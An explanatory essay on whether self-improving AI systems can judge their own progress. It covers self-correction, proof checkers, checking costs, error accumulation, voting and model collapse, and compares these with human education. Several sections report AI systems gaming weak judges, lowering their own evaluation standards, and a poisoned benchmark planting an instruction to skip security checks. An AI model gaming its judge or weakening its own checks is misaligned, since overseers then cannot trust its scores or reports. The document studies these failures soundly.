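Many early methods asked a model to criticise its answer and try again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this with and without access to the correct answers:

| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After two revisions, no outside help | With correct answers deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
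| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

In the last column, the process stopped as soon as an answer was right, so the model couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on this stopping rule. The models could often correct a wrong answer, but they couldn't identify which answers were wrong.

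Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent benefits came from extra computation. Copies of a model that debated each other, producing nine answers in total, got 83.0% of the mathematics problems right, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine separate answers.

Newer models do better, especially where answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks that included finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of logical conditions. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on that task from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Across the five models, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

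The results were weaker elsewhere. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. In Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell by a tenth. Averaged over all five models, revision still helped on every benchmark. But Stav and colleagues didn't compare it with a majority vote, so part of the gain may come from a second attempt rather than good self-judgement.

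Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 openly available models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. A short formula explains how the same habit can help one model and hurt another. If $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils, then

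$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1 - a)R - aH$$

When Llama 3.1 70B revised its answers to yes-or-no reading questions, it corrected 35% of its wrong answers ($R$) and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones ($H$). Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because 89% of its first answers were right and it had far more to spoil than to correct. With the same $R$ and $H$, a model that started at 80% would have gained about 2.6 points. Revision raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy is below $R/(R+H)$, which is about 87% here.

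If a self-improving system's answers improve but its judgement does not, it could reach a point where revision, which once helped, does harm. $R$, the share of its own errors that a model repairs, may even fall as models improve. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study by Li found that weaker models repair a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do, because the stronger models' errors are deeper.

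### When a proof checker is the judge

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, most of them from a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). So it made reportable progress on roughly one in eleven.

That success rate is useful only if someone can identify the successes. Suppose a model makes 4,000 attempts, 400 of them right, and the judge accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. The accepted pile contains 400 right answers and 1,080 wrong ones. A proof checker that accepts no invalid proofs would leave only right answers, however many wrong ones the model produced.

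About 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers had to check the others themselves. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). A proof checker catches that kind of mistake if the code covers the faulty step. One day was not long enough for people to read the remaining manuscripts carefully, so the small number of withdrawals doesn't show that the rest are correct.

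Even when proof code is complete, the checker confirms only that the code proves the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript and decide whether the result is worth having.

The release shows how much a capable model can produce when checking is reliable. It isn't itself a case of self-improvement, but a laboratory could train a later model on the proofs that passed, with little risk of teaching it false mathematics. Few other subjects offer training material that is both new and so thoroughly checked.

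### Learning to please a weak judge

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows what can happen when a language model judges its own answers or another model's. A model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers. Training then made it more likely to write the kind of answer it had accepted. Zhou compared its answers with the correct ones, which neither the model nor the judge ever saw.

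After two rounds, the judge passed 94% of answers, up from 72%, while the share of correct answers had gone from 21% to 20%. The model had learned to write shorter, tidier answers with wrong arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge became no more lenient, so the problem was the judge, not the training method.

Zhou also tested the answers on a panel of three other models, each from a different company, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before the training and 55% afterwards.

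The conditions were unusually bad, because Zhou had made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When it could reason normally, it got most problems right, and the difference between pass rate and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. Zhou explains that the judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the overstatement can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. This limit is reassuring for easy problems, but a system trying to extend its abilities has to work on problems it usually gets wrong.

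When the judge was told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of the wrong ones. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only 1%, so the same model already had enough knowledge to judge well but hadn't been using it.

This remedy worked because the judge, once allowed to reason, could solve about 93% of the problems where the answers were wrong. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will also reject correct answers to problems it can't solve. The method therefore protects a system from learning falsehoods but can't confirm discoveries beyond the judge's ability.

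*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) helps explain why self-training can look successful for a while. One judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% with no detectable gain in accuracy on held-out problems. The models did get more practice problems right during training. In the two cases examined closely, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 13 and 23 points, but the model's single preferred answer was right about as often as before, so the model had become more consistent but not measurably more capable. With weaker judges, accuracy fell, in one case to 2%.

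### What checking costs

Good judgement can also take a lot of computation. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured how much agents use when they try to improve while working through a series of tasks. The agents did 105 tasks in software repositories and 89 on a command line, using two language models whose weights stayed fixed. The paper counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes, and defined the "tax" as every token used to improve the agent instead of doing the tasks.

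Three of the methods generate changes to an agent's code or skills and test them on recent tasks. Improvement cost all three more than the tasks themselves did, in every setting. Checking made up most of that cost:

| Method | Share of the tax spent on checking |
|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 93.6% |

In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest sets of skills it already had, and 182 million on the tasks. Even if an AI could come up with ideas without using any tokens, the token overhead of self-improvement would fall by only 6% to 25%, unless the AI also needed fewer tests to find a good idea. Sceptics expect testing to be the same kind of bottleneck in AI research as a whole.

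Zhang, Li and Wang compared these three methods with a much simpler one. After every four tasks, the model reads records of the tasks it failed and rewrites a short note of advice to itself. The agent then uses the new note without any test of whether it helps. This method matched or beat the other three in every setting and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, it was 4.7 points more accurate and used 3.6% more tokens.

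The result doesn't mean that a system can do without a judge, because the benchmark's own tests had already identified the tasks the note-writer failed. Those tests gave it a reliable outside verdict without extra runs, while the other methods reran old tasks to get more verdicts.

Those extra verdicts were also weak evidence of whether an update helped, because each update was tested on only two or four recent tasks. If the old and new versions of an agent both have an even chance of succeeding at each of four tasks, the new version will still beat the old one 36% of the time. Testing on more tasks would make such mistakes rarer but require even more verdicts.

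The study is small, with one fixed order of tasks and no repeated runs. On one set of 89 tasks, the note beat Meta-Harness by one task. An improvement that takes many tokens to find could also be worthwhile if an agent used it for thousands of tasks instead of a hundred. Still, anyone who reports a gain from self-improvement should say how many tokens the checking took, because those tokens might have produced a larger gain if used differently.

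### Judges that change

A judge that never changes can become useless as the system improves. The problems may become so easy that they no longer separate good versions from better ones, or the system may learn the judge's weaknesses. Some researchers therefore let the judge improve too.

*J-Zero* (2026) describes a system in which one part sets problems, another solves them and a third judges the answers. Two similar earlier systems reached their best scores in the second round and then got worse. J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, having gained 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on tasks without them. Its judge trains on two kinds of answer pairs. One kind includes answers better than the solver can produce in one attempt, and the other teaches the judge to recognise answers below the solver's current level. Removing the first kind did more harm than removing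 the second. The judge kept learning about answers better than the solver's, so the solver could still learn from it.

A system that can change how it judges its own work can also lower its standards. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes a system that revised both its skills and the measure it used to evaluate reports. When the researchers removed the fixed examples that anchored this measure, the system passed almost every report. Its score on a separate measure of skills rose at the same time, so improvement on one measure did not show that the other still worked. The survey also describes a model whose code reviews became more favorable as the code got worse.

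Correcting one bias can introduce another. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), agents that write papers improve alongside agents that review them. A reviewer from an earlier method accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The new system collected the AI-written papers that each outgoing reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer no longer favoured AI papers, but it marked them down for being AI-written rather than for their quality, and was less accurate overall than the lenient one. The same approach worked better for mathematical proofs, where it found the most accurate grader with a third as much search as the earlier method.

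These cases show why a changing judge needs a fixed reference outside the system, since a higher score may only reflect more lenient scoring. Having the same judge score the old and new versions of the system rules this out, but it doesn't show that the judge is right. To check that, people need test cases whose correct verdicts they already know, and a rule that no new judge takes over until it has done well on them.

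The reference must also make different mistakes from the judge it is checking. Chen and colleagues put this in a formula. Let $b$ be the number of points that the judge's bias adds to a version's score, and let $\lambda$ be how strongly the outside check shares that bias. If the check has no other systematic error, it overstates the true gain, on average, by

$$\lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}})$$

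For example, suppose a judge scores long answers too highly, and during a run the answers gain ten points from length alone. An outside check with half as strong a bias toward length will overstate the improvement by five points. Using a model from another company doesn't guarantee a small $\lambda$, as Zhou's panel of three shows. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring $\lambda$ against something whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as running the code, a panel of experts or a fixed set of labelled answers.

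Such a reference is easiest to keep in mathematics, because a proof checker applies the same rules to hard and easy theorems. Labelled examples cover only the kinds of work that people have already judged. As a system moves on to unfamiliar work, such as choosing which research to pursue, people have to keep adding examples, and they may not know the right verdict on some of them for years.

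## Do errors pile up over many rounds, or get corrected?

A self-improving system may rely on its judge thousands of times, so even a judge that is right 99 times in 100 could make dozens of mistakes. How much these mistakes matter depends on whether later rounds repair them or build on them.

### How a small risk adds up

Suppose each round of self-improvement independently carries some chance of an undetected error that ruins the system and all its descendants. The figures below illustrate the arithmetic and don't estimate any real system's risk.

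| Chance of ruin in each round | Lineages surviving 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth each round | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1% at first, rising by a tenth each round | 98% | 0% | 0% |

A constant risk ruins every lineage eventually, however small it is. If $p_k$ is the chance of ruin in round $k$, then

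$$\text{share surviving} = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\cdots \approx e^{-(p_1+p_2+p_3+\cdots)}$$

The approximation works when the chance of ruin in each round is small. Some lineages survive forever if these chances have a finite sum and no single round is certain to be fatal. For example, if the chance starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each round, the sum is 0.1, and about 90% of lineages are never ruined.

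A lineage that won't survive forever can still last a very long time. If the risk in round $n$ is 1% divided by $n$, the risks add up without limit, so every lineage eventually ends in ruin, but half of them survive the first $10^{30}$ or so rounds.

Nobody knows which pattern real systems follow. A more capable system might check its successors better, which would lower the risk. It might also make changes that are harder to check, or damage its own judge. Experiments so far are too short to tell. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* compares studies including one with two training cycles, one with 15 self-edits and one with 100 search iterations. If each round carried a 1% risk of ruin, 86% of lineages would still survive 15 rounds. Researchers would need about 300 rounds in a row without ruin to be 95% confident that the per-round risk is below 1%.

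### How good the judge has to be

Most bad changes do limited damage, and good ones can make up for them. Suppose that out of 100 proposals, 10 would raise a system's score by one point, 30 would lower it by one point and the rest would do nothing. A judge that accepts 80% of the helpful changes gains eight points. If it also accepts 27% of the harmful ones, it loses about eight points, leaving the score roughly where it started.

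Now suppose the easy gains have run out and only 2 proposals in 100 help. The same judge gains 1.6 points from them, so accepting 5% of the harmful changes cancels the gain. A judge that accepts 10% of harmful changes throughout would have gained 5 points per 100 proposals early on, but would now lose 1.4. The system would start getting worse even though its judge was as good as before.

Many systems keep any change that raises the score on a small set of tasks, but scores can easily rise by luck, as AIDE²'s noisy grades showed. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that revised their own instructions. When no real gain was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these changes brought no improvement on a separate set of problems, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points.

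PACE replaces the rule with a series of imaginary bets:

1. It starts with a stake of 1 and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, ignoring tasks where both succeed or both fail.
2. On each remaining task it bets half its stake on the new version. The stake grows by half if the new version wins and shrinks by half if the old one does.
3. It accepts the change once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

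If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the stake can't average more than 1 and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A useless change is therefore accepted at most 5% of the time, even if the tester checks the stake after every task and stops whenever they like.

In one comparison, PACE also used about 18% fewer test problems than the simple rule because it stopped as soon as the evidence was clear. But it can miss part of a modest gain. When one available edit was worth about 18 points, the simple rule gained all 18 on average and PACE gained 14.

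### A budget for a lifetime of mistakes

The 5% limit in PACE applies to each proposal, so a system that tested 100 useless changes could still accept five of them on average. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit for the whole run instead. Their Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests, and one version gives test number $k$ an error allowance of

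$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)} = 0.05\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

The allowances are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. They shrink by design, to give the falling risk shown in the survival table. When we add them, everything cancels except the 0.05 at the start, so the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help is at most 5%, however long the run.

The drawback is that each test has to be stricter than the last. With PACE's bets and SGM's allowances, a change would need at least 10 wins to pass the first test, 19 to pass the tenth and 31 to pass the hundredth.

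Wu and colleagues used SGM to adjust one setting in a program for numerical calculations over 40 rounds, and repeated the run 2,000 times. A quick check on eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs, while SGM accepted none. SGM's final settings solved 77.7% of the problems on average, compared with 75.8% for the quick check, but SGM needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons. When they required more accurate answers from the program, the quick check accepted no useless or harmful changes either, and it reached the same result as SGM with less than a third as much testing.

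A plain 5% limit on each test did as well as SGM in this experiment and used slightly fewer resources. It also led to more improvement than SGM in each of four simulations with artificial data. The plain limit made more mistakes in those simulations, but nearly all the extra ones were changes that had no effect. A strict lifetime budget is most useful when a single bad change could do serious harm.

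Wu and colleagues also prove that reliability can limit how far such a system improves. If the strength of evidence from any one test is bounded, a system with a finite error budget will almost certainly stop accepting changes eventually. To keep improving for ever, it would need tests that supply increasingly strong evidence, or a sound way to share evidence between tests.

The guarantee covers only the test score, and it requires the judge, the test data and the budget record to stay out of the system's reach.

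### Errors within a long task

Each round of self-improvement is a long task with many steps that can go wrong. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analysed METR's data on agents' performance on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The results roughly fitted a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute a person would need to do the task. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

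People's success rate fell more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph may mix people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, after a new analysis of the data implied that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. But Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that curves of this kind can't show how the risk changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half 10%. After an hour, nearly all the attempts still going are on the easy tasks, so the average failure rate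 has fallen even though the rate for each task hasn't changed.

Zhao then measured errors step by step as a language model worked through a chain of simple calculations, each using the result of the one before. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 attempts. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. A second model also did worse on its early steps, by 31.5 percentage points, when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the drop. Multiplying success rates measured on short chains will therefore overestimate how reliable a model is on long ones.

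Success can decline gradually or drop suddenly as a task gets longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline across 36 combinations of model and task. In 28 of them, success fell by roughly the same proportion with each added step. The other eight had a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some length and then failing, so a short trial would not reveal the coming drop.

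These results concern agents that finish a task without anyone checking their work along the way. A self-improving system can discard a failed round, so the failure may only waste time, provided the judge detects it.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced a similar problem with early computers. In lectures at Caltech in 1952, published as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1956), John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from components that sometimes fail. His answer was redundancy, as Leverentz and Thomas (2018) summarise in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*. With enough redundancy, a machine can have a chance of error as close to zero as its designer likes, provided its parts fail independently and not too often.

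Take three independent checkers that are each wrong 1% of the time. A majority vote goes wrong only if at least two of them err together:

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

Voting can preserve information over many rounds, even when the voters are unreliable. Suppose a system has to remember a yes-or-no setting by copying it every round, and has a 1% chance of making a mistake each time. With one copy, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds without a mistake. Now suppose it keeps three copies, and every round three voters each write a new copy of the majority answer. If each voter errs 1% of the time, the majority has about a 0.03% chance of becoming wrong in each round, and a 97% chance of staying right for all 100. With nine copies and nine voters, it has about a 99% chance of staying right for a million rounds.

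The system has to keep doing this work. Gács (1986) points out that information stored in unreliable parts decays unless something actively maintains it.

Redundancy protects a setting from random damage whether the setting is right or wrong. It also can't correct errors that have a common cause, such as a flaw shared by three copies of a checker that vote on each result. If half of each checker's 1% error rate comes from the shared flaw and half from independent errors, the vote is still wrong about 0.5% of the time, and adding a thousand more such checkers would hardly help.

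### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models given the whole puzzle at once had failed with more than about six disks.

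Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a small model for each move, and gives it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. It repeats the call until one answer has come up three more times than any other. It discards answers that are unusually long or in the wrong format, because these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. The system made every move correctly.

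If each answer is right with probability $p$, the errors are independent and a move needs a lead of $k$ votes, the chance of completing $s$ moves is at least

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

For a model that is wrong 1% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing the million-move puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs slightly more votes per move.

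This is the best evidence that errors in long AI tasks don't have to accumulate. But the puzzle is an unusually favourable case, because every move has one right answer, people supplied the strategy, and no move was very hard for the model. In a preliminary test, the model tried 10,000 positions twice each and got none of them wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting.

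Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. On a few positions, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, which makes voting less accurate than a single answer. If a model is right 40% of the time and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. With 12 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 168 moves, and voting solved it in only 16% of attempts. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model plan eight moves ahead when its first answers disagreed, so that a bad move could be detected when it led to a contradiction. This raised the success rate to 56%.

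Redesigning an AI system is more like those hard positions, because nobody can give the system the complete strategy, and a model may favour the same bad idea every time.

Using different models as voters helps less than one might hope. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel of $n$ judges is worth, where $\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors:

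$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\phi}$$

With $\phi = 0.4$, nine judges are worth 2.1 independent votes, and a panel of any size is worth at most 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a real panel of nine judges from seven model families and found it was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

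Correlated errors may become a bigger problem as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. But the pattern varies with the task. On Checkers Jumping, different models did poorly on largely different positions, so a panel of different models might do well there.

### When models learn from their own output

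Errors can also pass from one model to the next through training data. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data.

Rare facts can be lost by chance when each new model learns only from documents written by the previous one. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and each new model learns from 1,000 documents. Even if the first model reproduces every frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of its 1,000 documents mentions the fact. The next model then can't learn the fact or pass it on. A fact found in one document in 100 would almost certainly survive that round.

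Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. If each generation adds its output to the original data instead of replacing it, the rare fact is always there to learn. They proved this for a simple statistical model, a linear regression. When new data replaced old, the error grew in proportion to the number of rounds. When the data accumulated, round $k$ added an error proportional to $1/k^2$, and

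$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

so the total error never exceeded 1.64 times that of the first round. As with the risk of ruin, a finite sum made the difference.

Both results can be right, because they describe different ways of handling data. AI developers have no reason to delete all human-written text, so the collapse that results from replacing it entirely is not a strong argument against self-improvement.

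The new data can still be wrong even when the old data is kept. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes later work in which one model set problems, another solved them, and the two increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Filtering out failed attempts before training can prevent some of this, and repeated checks can extend the protection over several rounds. But an unreliable checker can slow or reverse the improvement. The dispute has therefore moved from whether training on generated data always fails to how well anyone can check that data.

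### Going back to an earlier version

Unlike living things, software can be saved as a complete copy and restored later. Suppose 1% of rounds introduce a ruinous fault, and checks catch nine-tenths of these faults in time to restore an earlier version. The risk per round falls to 0.1%, and the share of lineages that survive 100 rounds rises from 37% to 90%. If each detected fault takes ten rounds to show itself, restoring earlier versions loses about a tenth of the system's progress, a modest loss for the improved chance of survival.

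An archive of several versions protects against errors better than a single backup. The Darwin Gödel Machine can build on older agents as well as its latest, so a bad edit harms only the agents descended from it. But a flaw in the first agent, or in the tests that all agents must pass, affects every branch.

Restoring an earlier version helps only if somebody notices the fault and knows when it began. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno planted misleading tasks in the benchmark that Hyperagents used. In response, the system gave its coding agent a permanent instruction to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks. Further rounds on a clean benchmark didn't remove the instruction, perhaps because those tasks didn't penalise insecure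 code. People could have removed it by restoring a version from before the instruction was added, but the scores alone gave them little reason to look for a fault.

Like the judge, the saved versions and the power to restore them have to stay outside the system's control.

Rolling back a system's code can't undo every loss. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object the robot has damaged. Restoring a software agent likewise doesn't retract private data it has published or bring back someone else's files it has deleted. Wu and colleagues add that rollback can't recover the computing time already spent, or the improvements the system might have found on another path. Rollback is therefore most useful for changes that a system tests in isolation before it acts on anything outside.

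## What human education and error correction show

People have been trying to improve their own thinking for thousands of years, though they can't save a copy of a mind and go back to it after a mistake. No other general intelligence has a long record of trying to improve itself. Efforts to improve individual minds have brought modest gains, many of which researchers have measured. Writing, mathematics and science have brought far larger gains that are much harder to measure.

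### Schooling

People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, partly because cleverer children stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's *How much does education improve intelligence?* (2018) combined 42 datasets, covering 615,812 people, from studies that used three methods to separate this effect from any effect of schooling itself. IQ scores average 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

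| Method | What researchers compared | Gain per extra year of education, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier test scores | People with similar scores when young who then had more or less education | 1.2 |
| Changes in the law | People who did and didn't have to stay in school longer | 2.1 |
| School-entry dates | Children of nearly the same age, one school year apart | 5.2 |

The largest figure is the weakest evidence of lasting ability. The children took the tests at about age ten, and no study in the collection followed them into adulthood. They also gained more on school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8).

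Changes in the law provide stronger evidence. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. The test scores of more than 100,000 young men entering military service implied a gain of 3.7 points per year of schooling, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*. Across all studies of this kind, the gains were no smaller in people who took the test in old age.

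The smallest figure is probably still too high. Suppose two people get the same test score at age ten, and only one goes to university. Because a childhood test is an imperfect guide, that person was probably already abler on leaving school, and the usual method credits the university with the difference. When Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues corrected for this in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024), using data on 6,766 British people, the estimated gain from a year of higher education fell from about 0.9 points to 0.4. The first two years seemed to help more than later ones. The exact figure is uncertain because they used a numeracy test to measure adult intelligence.

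Ritchie and Tucker-Drob call education "the most consistent, robust, and durable method yet to be identified" for raising intelligence. They couldn't tell whether the gains from successive years add up or level off. Most of the studies they analyzed tested particular skills, so the gains may not be in general ability. In a newer meta-analysis, *School changes minds* (2026), an extra year of school improved young children's ability to follow instructions, pay attention and resist impulses by 0.24 standard deviations, which would be about 3.6 points on an IQ scale.

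So schooling works, but slowly and at great expense, and every child has to start again from the beginning.

### A century of rising scores

Average IQ scores have also risen across whole populations, a trend called the Flynn effect. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found that average scores rose by 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013.

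Average IQ scores rose by about 29 points between 1909 and 2013. By 2013 standards, the average person in 1909 would have scored 71, and nearly half the population would have scored below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability. Since people in 1909 ran businesses and built aeroplanes, the scores must partly measure something narrower than general ability.

Norway's army has used the same intelligence test since 1954, which makes changes in scores unusually clear. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the rise until 1993 came mostly from puzzles about patterns of figures, while the later fall came from vocabulary and arithmetic. They attribute both trends to specific skills rather than general ability.

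The causes were not genetic. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) found the same rise and fall among brothers in the same Norwegian families. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that also found declines in seven European countries. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* suggests that Norwegian scores may have fallen because people now rely on digital tools for calculation and because the vocabulary test has become dated. If so, part of the decline comes from people leaving calculation to machines.

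The most recent meta-analysis, *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, covers more than 3,000 score changes up to 2025. The yearly change ranges from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability. According to the paper, a test may not measure quite the same thing in different generations, which limits how far anyone can interpret the trends.

If more intelligent populations had found it easier to raise their children's intelligence further, the gains in test scores should have sped up, but they slowed down. This is only weak evidence against runaway improvement in human minds, because the scores may never have tracked the ability that would make further improvement easier.

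### Exercising the brain

A quicker approach is to exercise a basic mental ability, such as memory, in the hope that everything that depends on it will improve. Many companies sell computer programs for this. Simons, Boot and colleagues' *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?* (2016) found that people get better at the tasks they practise, but found little evidence of any benefit in very different tasks or in everyday life.

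Gobet and Sala reached a firmer conclusion in *Cognitive Training* (2022), drawing on 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants. The training included memory exercises, video games, music and chess. On tasks unlike the training, people improved by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. The gain fell to zero when they counted only studies in which the comparison group did some other activity, and corrected for journals' preference for positive results. Someone who practises remembering items two steps back in a sequence will get better at remembering items three steps back, but won't do better on an IQ test.

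The most encouraging newer result comes from the ACTIVE trial, which enrolled 2,802 Americans aged 65 or over in 1998 and 1999 and randomly assigned them to train their memory, reasoning or speed of visual processing, or to do no training. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026), 40% of people who did the speed training and later refresher sessions were diagnosed with dementia over the next 20 years, compared with 49% of the untrained group. That would be a valuable benefit from a few weeks of exercises, but it is protection against decline rather than an increase in ability. The memory and reasoning training showed no significant effect, and the speed training result needs repeating in another trial because it was one success among several comparisons.

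### Training judgement

Teaching people to avoid particular mistakes works somewhat better. *Debiasing Decisions* reported that a single session with a computer game or a video reduced six common biases, and that the improvement lasted. But in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) found only 12 studies that tested people at least two weeks later, and one that tested whether the training helped in a different setting.

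A later, larger review suggests that the typical benefit is modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. The average improvement was 0.26 standard deviations, enough for a typical trained student to do better than about 60% of untrained ones. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of methodological bias.

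Some mistakes are much harder to train away than others. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an account of the same review by members of its team, reports that overconfidence responded well to practice with good feedback, but confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, hardly changed. This is a problem for a self-improving system because confirmation bias affects how people judge whether they have improved.

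Longer training may have larger effects. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, taught students for a semester and compared them with students in philosophy classes without the training. Biases fell by more than 0.8 standard deviations for four of the five rules of reasoning taught, and the effect lasted up to 16 months. One programme's results aren't enough to overturn the wider average, but they suggest that many of the earlier trials were too short.

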